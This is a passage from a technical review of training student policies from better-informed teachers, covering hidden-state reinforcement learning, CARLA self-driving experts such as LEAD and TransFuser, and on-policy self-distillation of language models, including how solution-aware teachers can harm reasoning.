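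Suppose the teacher pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is wrong 20% of the time. A student that has trained only on recordings of the teacher pulls lever 3 at random and gets a negative signal. In the recordings, a pull of lever 3 was strong evidence that lever 3 was correct. The student treats its own pull the same way:

- lever 3 is correct: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
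- one particular other lever is correct: 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02

There are four other levers, so the student acts as if lever 3 were correct with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. This rises to 95% after a second pull of lever 3 and a second negative signal. The correct calculation ignores the student's own choice because the student picked at random. It gives a probability of 6% after the first pull and under 2% after the second.

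Swamy and colleagues call this behaviour *latching*. In their experiments, latching students were right only one time in five, even after 2,000 pulls. Latching can depend on small details. If the signal in the example were wrong only 1% of the time, the first negative signal would outweigh the pull, and the student would usually switch levers. Latching may also explain the result in Corners, where the student's observations included its own previous action.

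Asking the teacher about the student's own runs does help here, because the teacher's labels no longer depend on which lever the student pulled, so the student learns to rely on the signals. Swamy and colleagues found that this worked wherever the signals carried any information. The walking robots in 2020 and 2021 trained similarly, on runs controlled by the student or by its imperfect estimates. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) also combines a memory with teacher labels on the student's own runs, for a robot that can block its own view.

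Randomness in the robot's movements limits how much a copy can learn about the state from its history. Suppose a sensor gives a misleading reading with a small probability δ. Song and colleagues show that if the movements are not random, each reading narrows down the state further, and an ideal copy with a full memory loses only an amount proportional to δ compared with the teacher, however long the task is. If the movements are random, new uncertainty can enter at every step, and in the worst case the loss grows with δ times the number of steps.

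Their experiments fit this pattern. As they added more random noise to the motors of the simulated humanoid and dog, training by reward overtook copying. Giving the student that copies more past images did not help.

A teacher can also be useful because of what it is asked to teach. Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, trained a policy to choose medical tests. Their teacher knows the diagnosis and the results of tests that nobody has ordered yet, so it needs no tests itself, but it ranks them by how much each would help a separate program that does not know the diagnosis. Averaging these rankings over patients who appear similar gives a reasonable guide to which test usually helps. The student therefore learns how to search for information, which the teacher in the lighthouse does not teach. On a set of brain tumour cases, the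 student got 90% of the possible gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the cost of testing.

### Choosing when to copy

Weihs and colleagues' own repair, ADVISOR, has the student copy the teacher only where copying is possible. They train a second, auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using the student's view. Where it matches the teacher, the missing information evidently does not matter. The method measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence *d* between the teacher's action probabilities and those of the auxiliary policy, and sets a weight

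w = e^(−αd),

where α controls how quickly the weight falls. The student's training loss is *w* times the imitation loss plus (1 − w) times the loss from ordinary reinforcement learning.

At the four doors, the auxiliary policy gives the teacher's action a probability of one third, so d = ln 3. With α = 4, the weight is 1/81, and the student learns almost entirely from reward. If the auxiliary policy gives the teacher's action a probability of 99%, the weight is 0.96, and the student mostly copies the teacher.

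ADVISOR scored the maximum of 1 in Poisoned Doors, probably because a teacher at the locked door would enter the right code, which is easy to copy because it never changes. The student learns which door to choose from reward and learns the code by imitating the teacher. In another test, the student had to cross a field of lava in the dark and could turn on a light. The teacher did not need the light and never used it. ADVISOR scored 0.80 out of 1, and every other group of methods scored 0.

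The drawback is that the teacher contributes nothing where the student cannot copy it. If that is nearly everywhere, the student must learn mostly by trial and error. When Li and colleagues hid part of a simulated four-legged robot's state from the student, ADVISOR performed like plain reinforcement learning. In one of Weihs and colleagues' more realistic tasks, finding an object in a house, ADVISOR learned faster than training on reward alone but ended with a slightly lower success rate, 29.9% against 31.6%.

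### Training a teacher that the student can follow

Another approach is to change the teacher, most simply by giving it less information. In a two-dimensional lighthouse task, Weihs and colleagues found that students did almost as well as possible when the teacher shared their field of view, and much worse when it could see even slightly further. *Racing the Clock* (2026) applies this idea to robots searching a building, comparing a planner that knows where the objects are with one that has to search room by room.

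Song and colleagues made the teacher less precise instead. They trained teachers with different amounts of motor noise and had students copy them in a setting with a fixed amount. The best teacher to copy had trained with more noise than the setting contained. A teacher whose movements go slightly wrong during training tends to act similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses those states.

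*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) trains the teacher and student together and penalises the teacher for actions the student cannot predict. At each step, the teacher's reward is the task reward minus a penalty for the divergence between its action probabilities and the student's. Computing this penalty directly would require producing a camera image at every step, which is slow. A third network therefore learns to predict the student's action from the teacher's information, so the real student needs images for only a fraction of the steps.

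In the main experiment, a simulated drone flies among pillars. The teacher is given the distance to every pillar, while the student has a camera with a limited field of view. Ordinary teachers avoided the pillars in more than 98% of flights, but often flew in directions the camera was not facing.

| Training method | Student's success rate |
|---|---|
| Copying recorded flights | 5% |
| DAgger | 8% |
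| Same networks, no influence of student on teacher | 38% |
| Full method | 46% |

With the full method, the teacher learned to turn the drone so that the camera faced the direction of flight, without an added reward for doing so. But most of the improvement over DAgger came from the network design, in which the teacher and student share the layers that turn features into actions, and it appeared even without the student's influence. Even with the full method, the drone failed in more than half of its flights.

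In a second task, a robot arm opens a drawer and can block its own camera. The teachers learned to keep the handle in view. Messikommer and colleagues report the student's success rate as 77% in the text and 88% in the table, but both are far above the rates for plain copying.

The penalty creates a conflict between doing the task well and being easy to copy, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each. In Mammadov and colleagues' tests, this method reduced the teacher's success rate from 100% to between 93% and 95% in three tasks. In a fourth, with a simulated running robot, the teacher's return fell by more than half.

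### Hiding what only the teacher knows

RAIL avoids the conflict by preventing the teacher from using its private information. Two networks, called *encoders*, convert the teacher's and the student's observations into comparable lists of numbers. Training pushes the encoders to make the two lists agree when they come from the same moment and differ otherwise. A fact that only the teacher can see does not help with this matching, so the encoders tend to drop it.

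The teacher then learns the task from reward, using only its encoder's output. After training, engineers replace the teacher's encoder with the student's and keep the same policy. In Corners, Mammadov and colleagues tried to predict the target corner from the teacher's encoded observations and were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They could predict the player's position, which both the teacher and the student observe, every time.

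The next table compares the students on three tasks. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles on all sides, while the student sees only those in front and has to turn to see the rest. In CollectHealth, the student has to find boxes in a room using a camera.

| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded runs | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
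| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward alone, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

In the first two tasks, RAIL only matched a student that learned from reward alone, without a teacher, so its advantage over that student came from tasks with images. RAIL also did better with the running robot, with a return of about 2,510 against 1,824.

The reward must not change the encoders. When the researchers allowed it to, the teacher still succeeded every time in Corners, but the student's success rate fell to 28% because the encoders had begun to pass on the target's location. Mammadov and colleagues do not guarantee that all private information disappears. The method also needs observations from both sides at the same moments, which a simulator can easily supply but recordings from different occasions cannot.

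The same researchers published an earlier version, *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, in May 2026. It used two separate encoders, while RAIL's encoders share some layers, and it reached the same 100% success in TunnelVision and 98% in CollectHealth. But when the researchers separated RAIL's encoders, its success in TunnelVision fell to 60%, so the result seems to depend on details of the setup.

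### Keeping the teacher one step ahead

Li and colleagues let the teacher use everything it knows but never let it get far ahead. Their method, guided policy optimisation (GPO), repeats four steps:

1. The teacher acts and collects experience.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the teacher, using the full state.
3. The student learns to copy the improved teacher.
4. The teacher goes back to the student's policy.

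The two doors with unequal prizes show why this works. Suppose both policies start by opening each door half the time, and each improvement multiplies an action's probability by e^(reward/2) and rescales. When the prize is on the left, the teacher's probability of opening the left door rises from 50% to 73%. When it is on the right, that probability falls to 38%, a smaller change because the prize is smaller. The student copies the average, which is 55%. The teacher then restarts from 55% in both cases, and the next round brings the student to 60%. With improvements of this size, the student ends up opening the left door about 98% of the time. With smaller improvements, such as e^(reward/4), its probability of opening that door gradually approaches 100%, which is the best it can do.

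A student that copies many small improvements keeps the information about how large the rewards are, which is lost when it copies a finished teacher. Li and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the student's policy changes just as it would if it were learning from reward directly. The benefit is that the teacher has full information for the difficult part, learning from reward, and the student only has to copy.

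The two practical versions of GPO replace the full reset with a limit on how far the teacher may move from the student, and they also train the student partly by reward. They generally did better than all the other methods in simulated robot tasks with noisy sensors and no speed readings, and in most of 15 memory games. They did worse than plain reinforcement learning in one hard memory game, where the student's network could not remember enough to follow the teacher. The limit has to be tuned, because a tighter one helps in such cases and a looser one helps in easy games. GPO also has to train its own teacher, so it can't use one that engineers already have.

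### Giving the full state only to the critic

Training can also use the full state without a teacher. Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates how much return to expect. If an action leads to a higher return than the critic estimated, training makes that action more likely. Only the actor is needed after training, so the critic's input can include anything in the simulator. The critic supplies no actions to copy, so there is no imitation gap.

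This helps because a critic with the student's view must give the same estimate to states that look alike to the student. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) proves, for a simple kind of critic, that access to the state removes the resulting errors. The critic may also need the student's history, because a critic that sees only the state can push training in the wrong direction. According to *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025), the critic does not need the whole state, and other privileged signals can help without biasing the training. *Reinformed Dreamer* notes that methods in which the policy learns from a model of its world still lack a detailed theory.

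In Li and colleagues' experiments, a critic given the full state clearly helped in the robot tasks but helped less in the memory games. Even with such a critic, the student has to discover good behaviour for itself. In Poisoned Doors, every wrong code earns 0, so the critic has no success to learn from until the student happens to enter the right one.

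## A driving policy trained by an expert that sees through walls

Self-driving researchers often train a student policy to imitate a teacher that has more information. Paying people to drive in a simulator is expensive, so researchers record a program that drives using the simulator's own data. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) changed what such a program reacts to. The program scored no higher, but a student trained on the new recordings scored 50% higher on one test.

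### The expert and its student

The study uses CARLA, a driving simulator with towns, traffic, pedestrians and weather. CARLA allows *closed-loop tests*, in which the policy's actions determine what it observes next. If the car drifts left, the next camera image shows the road from further left.

The teacher, which driving researchers call the expert, is a rule-based program named PDM-Lite. It plots a path to the destination with a point every 10 cm and bends it around obstacles such as parked cars. It then chooses a speed based on the speed limit, the distance to other vehicles and a forecast of possible collisions. For the forecast, it gets the exact position, size and speed of the vehicles and pedestrians around the car, including those behind buildings.

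The student, TransFuser v5 (TFv5), is a neural network with a front camera and a lidar. It receives the position of the next route marker, but not the expert's path. It learns to output the path and speed that the expert chose.

Nguyen and colleagues describe three mismatches between expert and student, one of which is in visibility. In an example from an earlier draft of theirs, the expert stops for a fire truck before the student can see it. The recording then shows a car stopping for no visible reason. Because of policy averaging, the best copy would sometimes stop in such places and sometimes not. The network may also learn to brake for something irrelevant that happened to be in the picture.

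The expert and the student also differ in how uncertain they are. Suppose the car is waiting to make a 4-second turn across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car 60 m away arrives in 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h, but in 3.6 seconds at 60 km/h. The expert knows the exact speed, so it can take narrow gaps safely. A student that copies this habit has to estimate the speed from its sensors, and a small error can cause a crash.

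The third mismatch is in intent, meaning information about the route. If the car has to change lanes to reach an exit, the expert gets this information well in advance. On a poster about the study, Nguyen and colleagues show a case where the student's single route marker indicates the lane change too late, and the student oversteers and crashes.

### Changing only the recordings

To reduce the first two mismatches, Nguyen and colleagues changed how the expert chooses its speed. The new expert, LEAD, ignores vehicles and pedestrians that the student cannot detect, as well as traffic lights outside the camera's view. It brakes for visible hazards nearby and slows down at night and in heavy rain. When turning across traffic, it treats other vehicles as twice their real length, width and height. According to *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, the reductions for poor visibility lower the target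 speed by at most 1.75 metres per second in total.

LEAD also slows at junctions where buildings or parked cars block the view, whether or not anything is coming. The student can learn this because it can see that its view is blocked. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) teaches the same habit with pairs of recordings, one with a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle and one without. The expert slows before the obstacle in both and brakes only after a pedestrian appears.

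CARLA's *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The main penalties are 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for ignoring a stop sign. A policy that completes 90% of a route, hits one car and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8.

Nguyen and colleagues trained TFv5 on recordings from each expert, using the same network, the same routes and about the same amount of data. The average score over three trained students rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on the Longest6 v2 benchmark and from 83.6 to 84.9 on the Bench2Drive benchmark. The experts scored about the same as each other, 73 on Longest6 v2 and 97 on Bench2Drive, so the improvement did not come from a higher-scoring expert.

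The whole gain on Longest6 v2 came from fewer infractions. The students completed slightly less of each route, 63% against 71%, although this figure varied a lot between training runs. The experiment changed the expert's view and its safety margins together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The published paper attributes the gain to both changes, while the earlier draft attributes it to visibility alone.

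### Why one benchmark moved and the other hardly did

Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m, each with one dangerous situation. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of up to about 2 km, and *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) counts between 5 and 21 dangerous situations per route. Penalties multiply, so a small improvement in each situation compounds into a large one over a long route.

Suppose a policy always finishes its route, and in each dangerous situation has a probability *q* of hitting one car. Each situation then multiplies the average score by (1 − q) + 0.6q = 1 − 0.4q. With *n* independent situations, the average score is

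100 × (1 − 0.4q)ⁿ.

If *q* falls from 20% to 15%, the score on a route with one situation rises from 92 to 94. On a route with 12 situations, it rises from 37 to 48. These gains of 2 and 11 points are close to what Nguyen and colleagues measured.

Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different fix. They used reinforcement learning in CARLA to further train a policy that had first learned by imitation. Its score rose from 13.1 to 37.4 on Longest6 v2, but only from 85.1 to 85.9 on Bench2Drive.

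A policy can therefore score well on Bench2Drive even if it would soon crash on a longer drive. *Success rate*, the share of routes completed without an infraction, is a stricter measure. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) adds that policies tested on Bench2Drive have usually seen its towns in training. Longest6 v2 has the same weakness.

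### Steering by the next marker

Even with the new recordings, TFv5 made serious mistakes in clear weather and light traffic. If the next route marker was in the neighbouring lane, the student steered hard towards it and ignored the vehicles in between. It did the same when the marker was inside an obstacle. If the marker was in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent.

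Nguyen and colleagues trace this partly to the network's design. Most of TFv5 was a large network that combined the sensor data into a picture of the scene. The marker entered only at the end, through a much smaller network that adjusted the path. That network had little capacity to weigh the marker against the traffic, so the marker dominated. The student also chose its speed without using the marker, so it could swerve without slowing down.

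They removed the small network and fed the marker into the large one, alongside the information about the scene. This raised the scores to 40.7 on Longest6 v2 and 87.3 on Bench2Drive. They then gave the student the previous, current and next markers, and during training switched to a new marker when the car was within 3 m of the current one instead of 7.5 m, which raised the scores to 42.1 and 89.3. The last gain on Longest6 v2 is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the gain on Bench2Drive is clear.

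The table shows the combined effect on the student, now called TFv6. The infractions are from Longest6 v2, per kilometre driven.

| Student | Longest6 v2 score | Bench2Drive score | Vehicles hit | Red lights run | Route deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFv5, original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 | 1.37 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| TFv5, LEAD expert | 34.1 | 84.9 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| TFv6, LEAD expert | 42.1 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

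Route deviations, in which the car strays more than 30 m from its route, more than tripled between the last two rows. The old habit of steering blindly for the next marker usually brought a car that had drifted off course back to its route. The new student avoids traffic better but recovers less well from its own errors.

With more data, extra sensors and a larger image network, TFv6 reached 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95 on Bench2Drive. According to the project's code page, kesai-labs' *LEAD* (2025), TFv6 used a few hand-written driving rules in these tests, though results without them should be comparable. On 12 km routes through a town withheld from training, TFv6 scored only 3.5, compared with 1.1 for TFv5 and 36.3 for the original expert.

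### The brake light

The expert in the recordings is always on its route, so its path usually leads towards the next marker. A student that watches the road and one that heads for the marker would therefore make similar predictions on most recordings, but they behave differently when a truck is in the way.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this kind of mistake with an imaginary car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. It can predict the driver's braking by looking for pedestrians, or much more easily by looking at the light.

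Suppose a one-minute recording has 600 images, and the driver brakes once for 3 seconds. The light responds one image late. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong only in the first image of braking and the first image after it, so it is 99.7% accurate on the recording. But when the policy drives the car, the light is off at the start. The policy never brakes, even for a pedestrian, because only braking turns the light on.

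The network drives better with the dashboard covered, even though it has less information. Unlike the student in the fire truck example, it has the fact it needs, but a cue on the dashboard predicts the teacher's actions more easily.

de Haan and colleagues produced the effect in several simple tasks by adding the previous action to what the policy sees. In the video game Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the policy without it, but earned less when it played. They also cite a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that was given the car's recent positions predicted recorded driving better than one that was not, but covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

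They fix this by training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. To find out which subset to use, they either let the policy act and measure its reward, or ask the expert what it would do in selected situations. Both methods gather evidence that the original recordings do not contain.

### What tests on recorded drives miss

A common way to test a driving policy is to show it images from a recorded drive and measure how far its planned path is from the one the driver took. This is cheap and safe, and the recordings can come from real roads. But the recording plays out the same way whatever the policy plans, so the test never shows the consequences of a mistake.

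Those consequences can build up quickly. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) cites a proof by Ross and Bagnell that a copy's total error can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose a copy makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 along the expert's path, but once it makes a mistake while driving, it gets every later step wrong. On a 100-step recording of the expert, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average. When the copy is driving, it averages about 5 mistakes over 100 steps and about 19 over 200.

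Tests on recordings also average over many uneventful moments, which can hide reliance on a wrong cue. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) studied a network that turns camera images into a detailed map of its surroundings and plans from that map. Giving the planner a coarser, narrower map raised its driving score on Bench2Drive from 66.9 to 82.6 but barely changed its average error on recordings, from 1.45 m to 1.43 m. They suspect that the original planner had memorised landmarks. Hiding the left and right edges of that planner's map, without retraining it, raised the driving score to 71.8 and left the error on recordings at 1.45 m.

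### Real roads

Nguyen and colleagues also used three datasets of real driving. NAVSIM v1 scores four-second plans for safety, progress and comfort, with recorded traffic that doesn't react to the plan. NAVSIM v2 adds artificial images of the same scenes from slightly different positions, to test whether a policy can recover from small errors. The Waymo dataset focuses on rare, dangerous situations and compares plans with paths that people rated from 0 to 10.

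Adding CARLA training data raised the score of a camera-only version of TFv6 from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM v1, from 28.3 to 31.4 on NAVSIM v2 and from 7.51 to 7.76 on the Waymo dataset. But this training used only CARLA's labels for what is in each scene, not the expert's driving. The gains are therefore evidence that simulated images help a network recognize what is in real ones, but not that a teacher with a restricted view produces better driving on real roads. In addition, none of the three tests is fully closed-loop.

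*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) tested the camera-only model in closed loop, using a simulator built from recordings of real drives. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded path, and otherwise scores according to its progress. The model averaged 26.5%. Training it further to copy the human drivers in such recordings cut its average error on recordings from 4.34 m to 0.60 m, but its driving score fell to 12.8%. Training it on its own driving, with a better-informed teacher labelling each situation, gave a larger error of 1.67 m but a driving score of 41.8%.

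More copying can help. A second model in the same study improved from 3.9% to 25.2% when it copied the recordings, and to 37.1% when it learned from its own driving.

### How later work bears on LEAD

The clearest support comes from *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Berlin. In their method, an expert takes over when the student is about to crash, and the student then trains on what the expert did. The expert considers only vehicles and pedestrians within the student's field of view. When the group removed this restriction and kept the rest of the method, the student's score on Bench2Drive fell from 90.3 to 89.0, about the same difference as in the LEAD experiment, and its success rate fell from 73.5% to 69.9%.

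Their results also suggest that restricting the expert can make it perform worse. The new expert scored 55 on Longest6 v2, compared with 73 for PDM-Lite, and Zhong and colleagues attribute part of the drop to its narrower view. Still, training with the weaker expert doubled the student's score on that benchmark, from 22 to 44.

A teacher can be hard to copy even if it sees what the student sees. Da Col and colleagues compared teachers in a simpler simulator where teacher and student had the same view. A teacher with a memory drove 3.7 km between infractions and its student 2.1 km, while a teacher without a memory drove 3.2 km and its student 2.9 km. The student had no memory, so it could not reproduce decisions that depended on earlier events.

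Matching the teacher's view to the student's does not stop a student from relying on the wrong cues. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models in CARLA on familiar situations and on altered versions at the same locations, with changes such as animals in place of pedestrians and roads completely blocked by trucks or hay bales. Success rates fell by 22.8% on average in the altered versions. TFv5's success rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, and in one case the model correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

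The model PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, from 85.0% to 58.0%. It receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so missing information cannot explain its failures. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models had learned patterns that recur in CARLA instead of general ideas such as "obstacle" and "free road". They did not test TFv6.

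## A language model taught by a copy that has seen the answer

Since early 2026, developers of language models have also used a teacher that, unlike the driving expert, is the same network as its student. The only difference is that the teacher's prompt contains the solution to the problem. This method, called *on-policy self-distillation*, can quickly raise scores on familiar kinds of problems, but it has also cut one model's score on new mathematics problems by about 40%.

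### How the method works

Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker gives one score to an attempt that may run to thousands of words, and the score doesn't show which step was wrong. A teacher can give feedback on every word, but a larger teacher costs more to run. Self-distillation replaces the larger teacher with a better-informed one. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, describe the training loop:

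1. The student gets a problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a copy of the model, gets the problem, a correct solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing itself. At each position in the attempt, it gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).
3. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss. In the original version, the teacher never changes.

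Let *x* be the problem, *c* the solution and y₍<t₎ the part of the attempt before position *t*. The student's probability for a token *v* is p(v) = π(v | x, y₍<t₎), and the teacher's is q(v) = π(v | x, c, y₍<t₎), where π is the same model in both cases at the start of training. The loss is the average over all positions of

Σᵥ q(v) ln [q(v) / p(v)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. Its slope with respect to the student's raw score for a token is p(v) − q(v), so training raises the tokens that the teacher rates higher than the student does and lowers the others.

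Suppose the student has just written a step that happens to be right. It gives "Wait" a probability of 30% and "So" a probability of 70%. The teacher's prompt contains the same step in a correct solution, so the teacher gives 2% and 98%. The loss at this position is

0.02 ln(0.02/0.30) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.70) = 0.28,

and training makes "Wait" less likely. That is good advice for this problem. But nothing in the student's view shows that the step was right, so the student may also learn to write "Wait" less often after similar steps that are wrong.

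The method is attractive because it takes little compute. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, for 50 steps. The model's average score on competition mathematics rose from 34.0% to 38.0% after 0.66 hours of GPU time. Reinforcement learning on the same problems took 114 hours and reached 37.1%. However, self-distillation lowered the average scores of the 4B and 8B versions by two to three points.

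The extra information can be a record of a stronger model's actions instead of a worked solution. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher such a record in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, because companies often hide their best models' reasoning and show only the actions. They combined self-distillation with a reward for completing tasks. In some cases, this combination worked better than the usual approach of copying the stronger model's full reasoning and then training by reward.

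### What the solution does to the reasoning

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) first looked at what a model writes when it has the solution. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before giving its final write-up, and chose 100 mathematics problems that it normally solved between 12.5% and 50% of the time. They also counted its uses of ten words that often signal uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

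| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution only | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer the model wrote earlier with the full solution in its prompt | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The text gets shorter, and uncertainty words also become less frequent, falling from 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5. When the model has the solution in its prompt, asking it to start from scratch and express as much uncertainty as possible helps only a little. It then writes 31.4 uncertainty words in 3,098 tokens.

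In one example, the problem is to count the ways to place eight rooks on a 9 × 9 chessboard so that none attacks another and all stand on the same colour. Without the solution, the model went through several general counting methods before finding that squares of one colour split into two separate groups, which makes the count easy. With the solution, it went almost directly to the two groups. Both attempts reached the correct answer, 40,320, but only the attempt made without the solution shows how to find the idea of splitting the squares.

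### Correct answers that teach a bad habit

To test whether this difference matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two sets of 800 correct responses. The model had written one set without help and the other with the full solution in its prompt. The table gives the scores on four mathematics tests, including AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American competition.

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
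|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| After 800 unguided answers | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| After 800 solution-guided answers | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

An automatic checker would accept every response in both sets, because it compares only the final answer with the correct one, regardless of whether the response searched for the idea or started from it. The guided responses skip the search because the model that wrote them had already seen the solution. A student that copies them learns to commit to an approach early, without the solution that made it safe to do so.

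The two sets also differ in length, about 12,000 tokens against 2,000, so this experiment alone does not show that the loss of hesitation caused the damage. To test the words directly, Kim and colleagues trained the model by ordinary reinforcement learning but penalised each of the ten words wherever it appeared, even in correct attempts. The responses became shorter and the scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. The researchers suggest the list misses longer phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure".

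This is good evidence that hesitation helps the model reason. It doesn't show whether the hesitant words themselves help or the work that follows them does, because a model that writes "wait" often goes on to check a step, and the penalty discourages both.

Self-distillation itself had a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues used a version called SDPO with a fixed teacher, the 7B model's AIME24 score fell by about 40% in relative terms, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. The teacher's predictions differed most from the student's at words that express uncertainty. At "Hmm", the divergence was 4 to 7 times the average. Letting the teacher slowly follow the student made the damage worse, because each round of training produced a more confident teacher.

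One AIME24 problem shows how such a model can fail. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the two rows add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. The self-distilled model correctly derived that the top row's digits must add up to 8 and that the two digits in each column must add up to 9. It then used only the second condition to count the grids, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The model trained by reinforcement learning used both conditions, tested its result on several grids and gave the correct answer, 45.

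### Why the method helped in chemistry

In chemistry, the original SDPO training records had shown the opposite. Scores rose faster than under reinforcement learning, while the responses became much shorter.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the questions are. The chemistry data contain 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and a tenth of these questions serve as the test. A student can learn a procedure for each type and then has little left to search for. The mathematics data contain about 14,000 different problems, and the tests use problems outside that set.

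They checked this by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on those problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, self-distillation fell behind reinforcement learning even on the training problems. On new problems, the damage was worst when the training set was smallest. The chemistry test could not have revealed such damage because it uses the same six question types as the training.

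### Why the loss cannot reach zero

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, calculate how much of the loss training can never remove. Let *Z* be everything the student sees, *R* the solution and *A* the next token that the teacher would choose. By policy averaging, the best student gives each token its average probability q̄ over all the solutions that fit *Z*. The loss that remains is the average divergence of the teacher from q̄, which equals

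I(A; R | Z),

the *conditional mutual information* between the token and the solution. It measures how much the solution would help to predict the teacher's next token for someone who already has everything in the student's view. It is zero only if the solution would not help at all.

Suppose that, as far as the student can work out, a problem is equally likely to need factoring or substitution. The teacher knows which, and gives the right method a probability of 90%. The best student gives each method 50%, and the remaining loss is

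0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

Some versions of self-distillation swap *p* and *q* in the divergence. The best student is then a rescaled geometric mean of the teacher's distributions. In this example, that student also assigns 50% to each method, and the remaining loss is 0.51.

The solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, unlike the prize behind one of four doors, so a sufficiently capable student could work it out and close the gap with the teacher. The remaining loss therefore depends on the student's ability as well as on what it sees. The exact result also assumes the plain loss above, while most implementations limit each token's contribution.

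Hossain and colleagues also prove that the best student is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that a 7B model became more certain during self-distillation (the average entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 0.378 to 0.248). A teacher with the solution starts out much more certain than the student, so moving towards the average of such teachers can make the student more confident without making it better informed.

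### Does the student store the answers?

The ideal student averages over solutions and retains nothing about any particular one. In real training, each problem is paired with its own solution, so the network could also learn to connect the two. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and credits it to earlier work. Each update has a useful part and a part specific to the solution in the teacher's prompt. Once the student has learned most of the useful part, the specific part dominates, and the student learns shortcuts that depend on the answer. This would explain why scores often peak early and then decline.

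Their fix gives the teacher less weight where the teacher and student disagree strongly. It improved accuracy in four scientific fields, but the link between large disagreements and stored answers is still mainly theoretical.

Leakage can also appear in what the student writes. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) includes an example in which a model trained by self-distillation appealed to a "reference solution" while solving a problem, though its prompt contained no such solution. Zhang counted shortcuts of this kind, such as jumping to a conclusion before establishing the steps that lead to it. Over 21 checkpoints, the standard method averaged 13.0 cases and Zhang's repair averaged 7.5. At the last checkpoint, the counts were 23 and 18.

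The repair uses two teachers, one with the whole solution and one with only the first half of the reasoning. It builds its target from

ln q_half(v) + λ [ln q_full(v) − ln q_half(v)],

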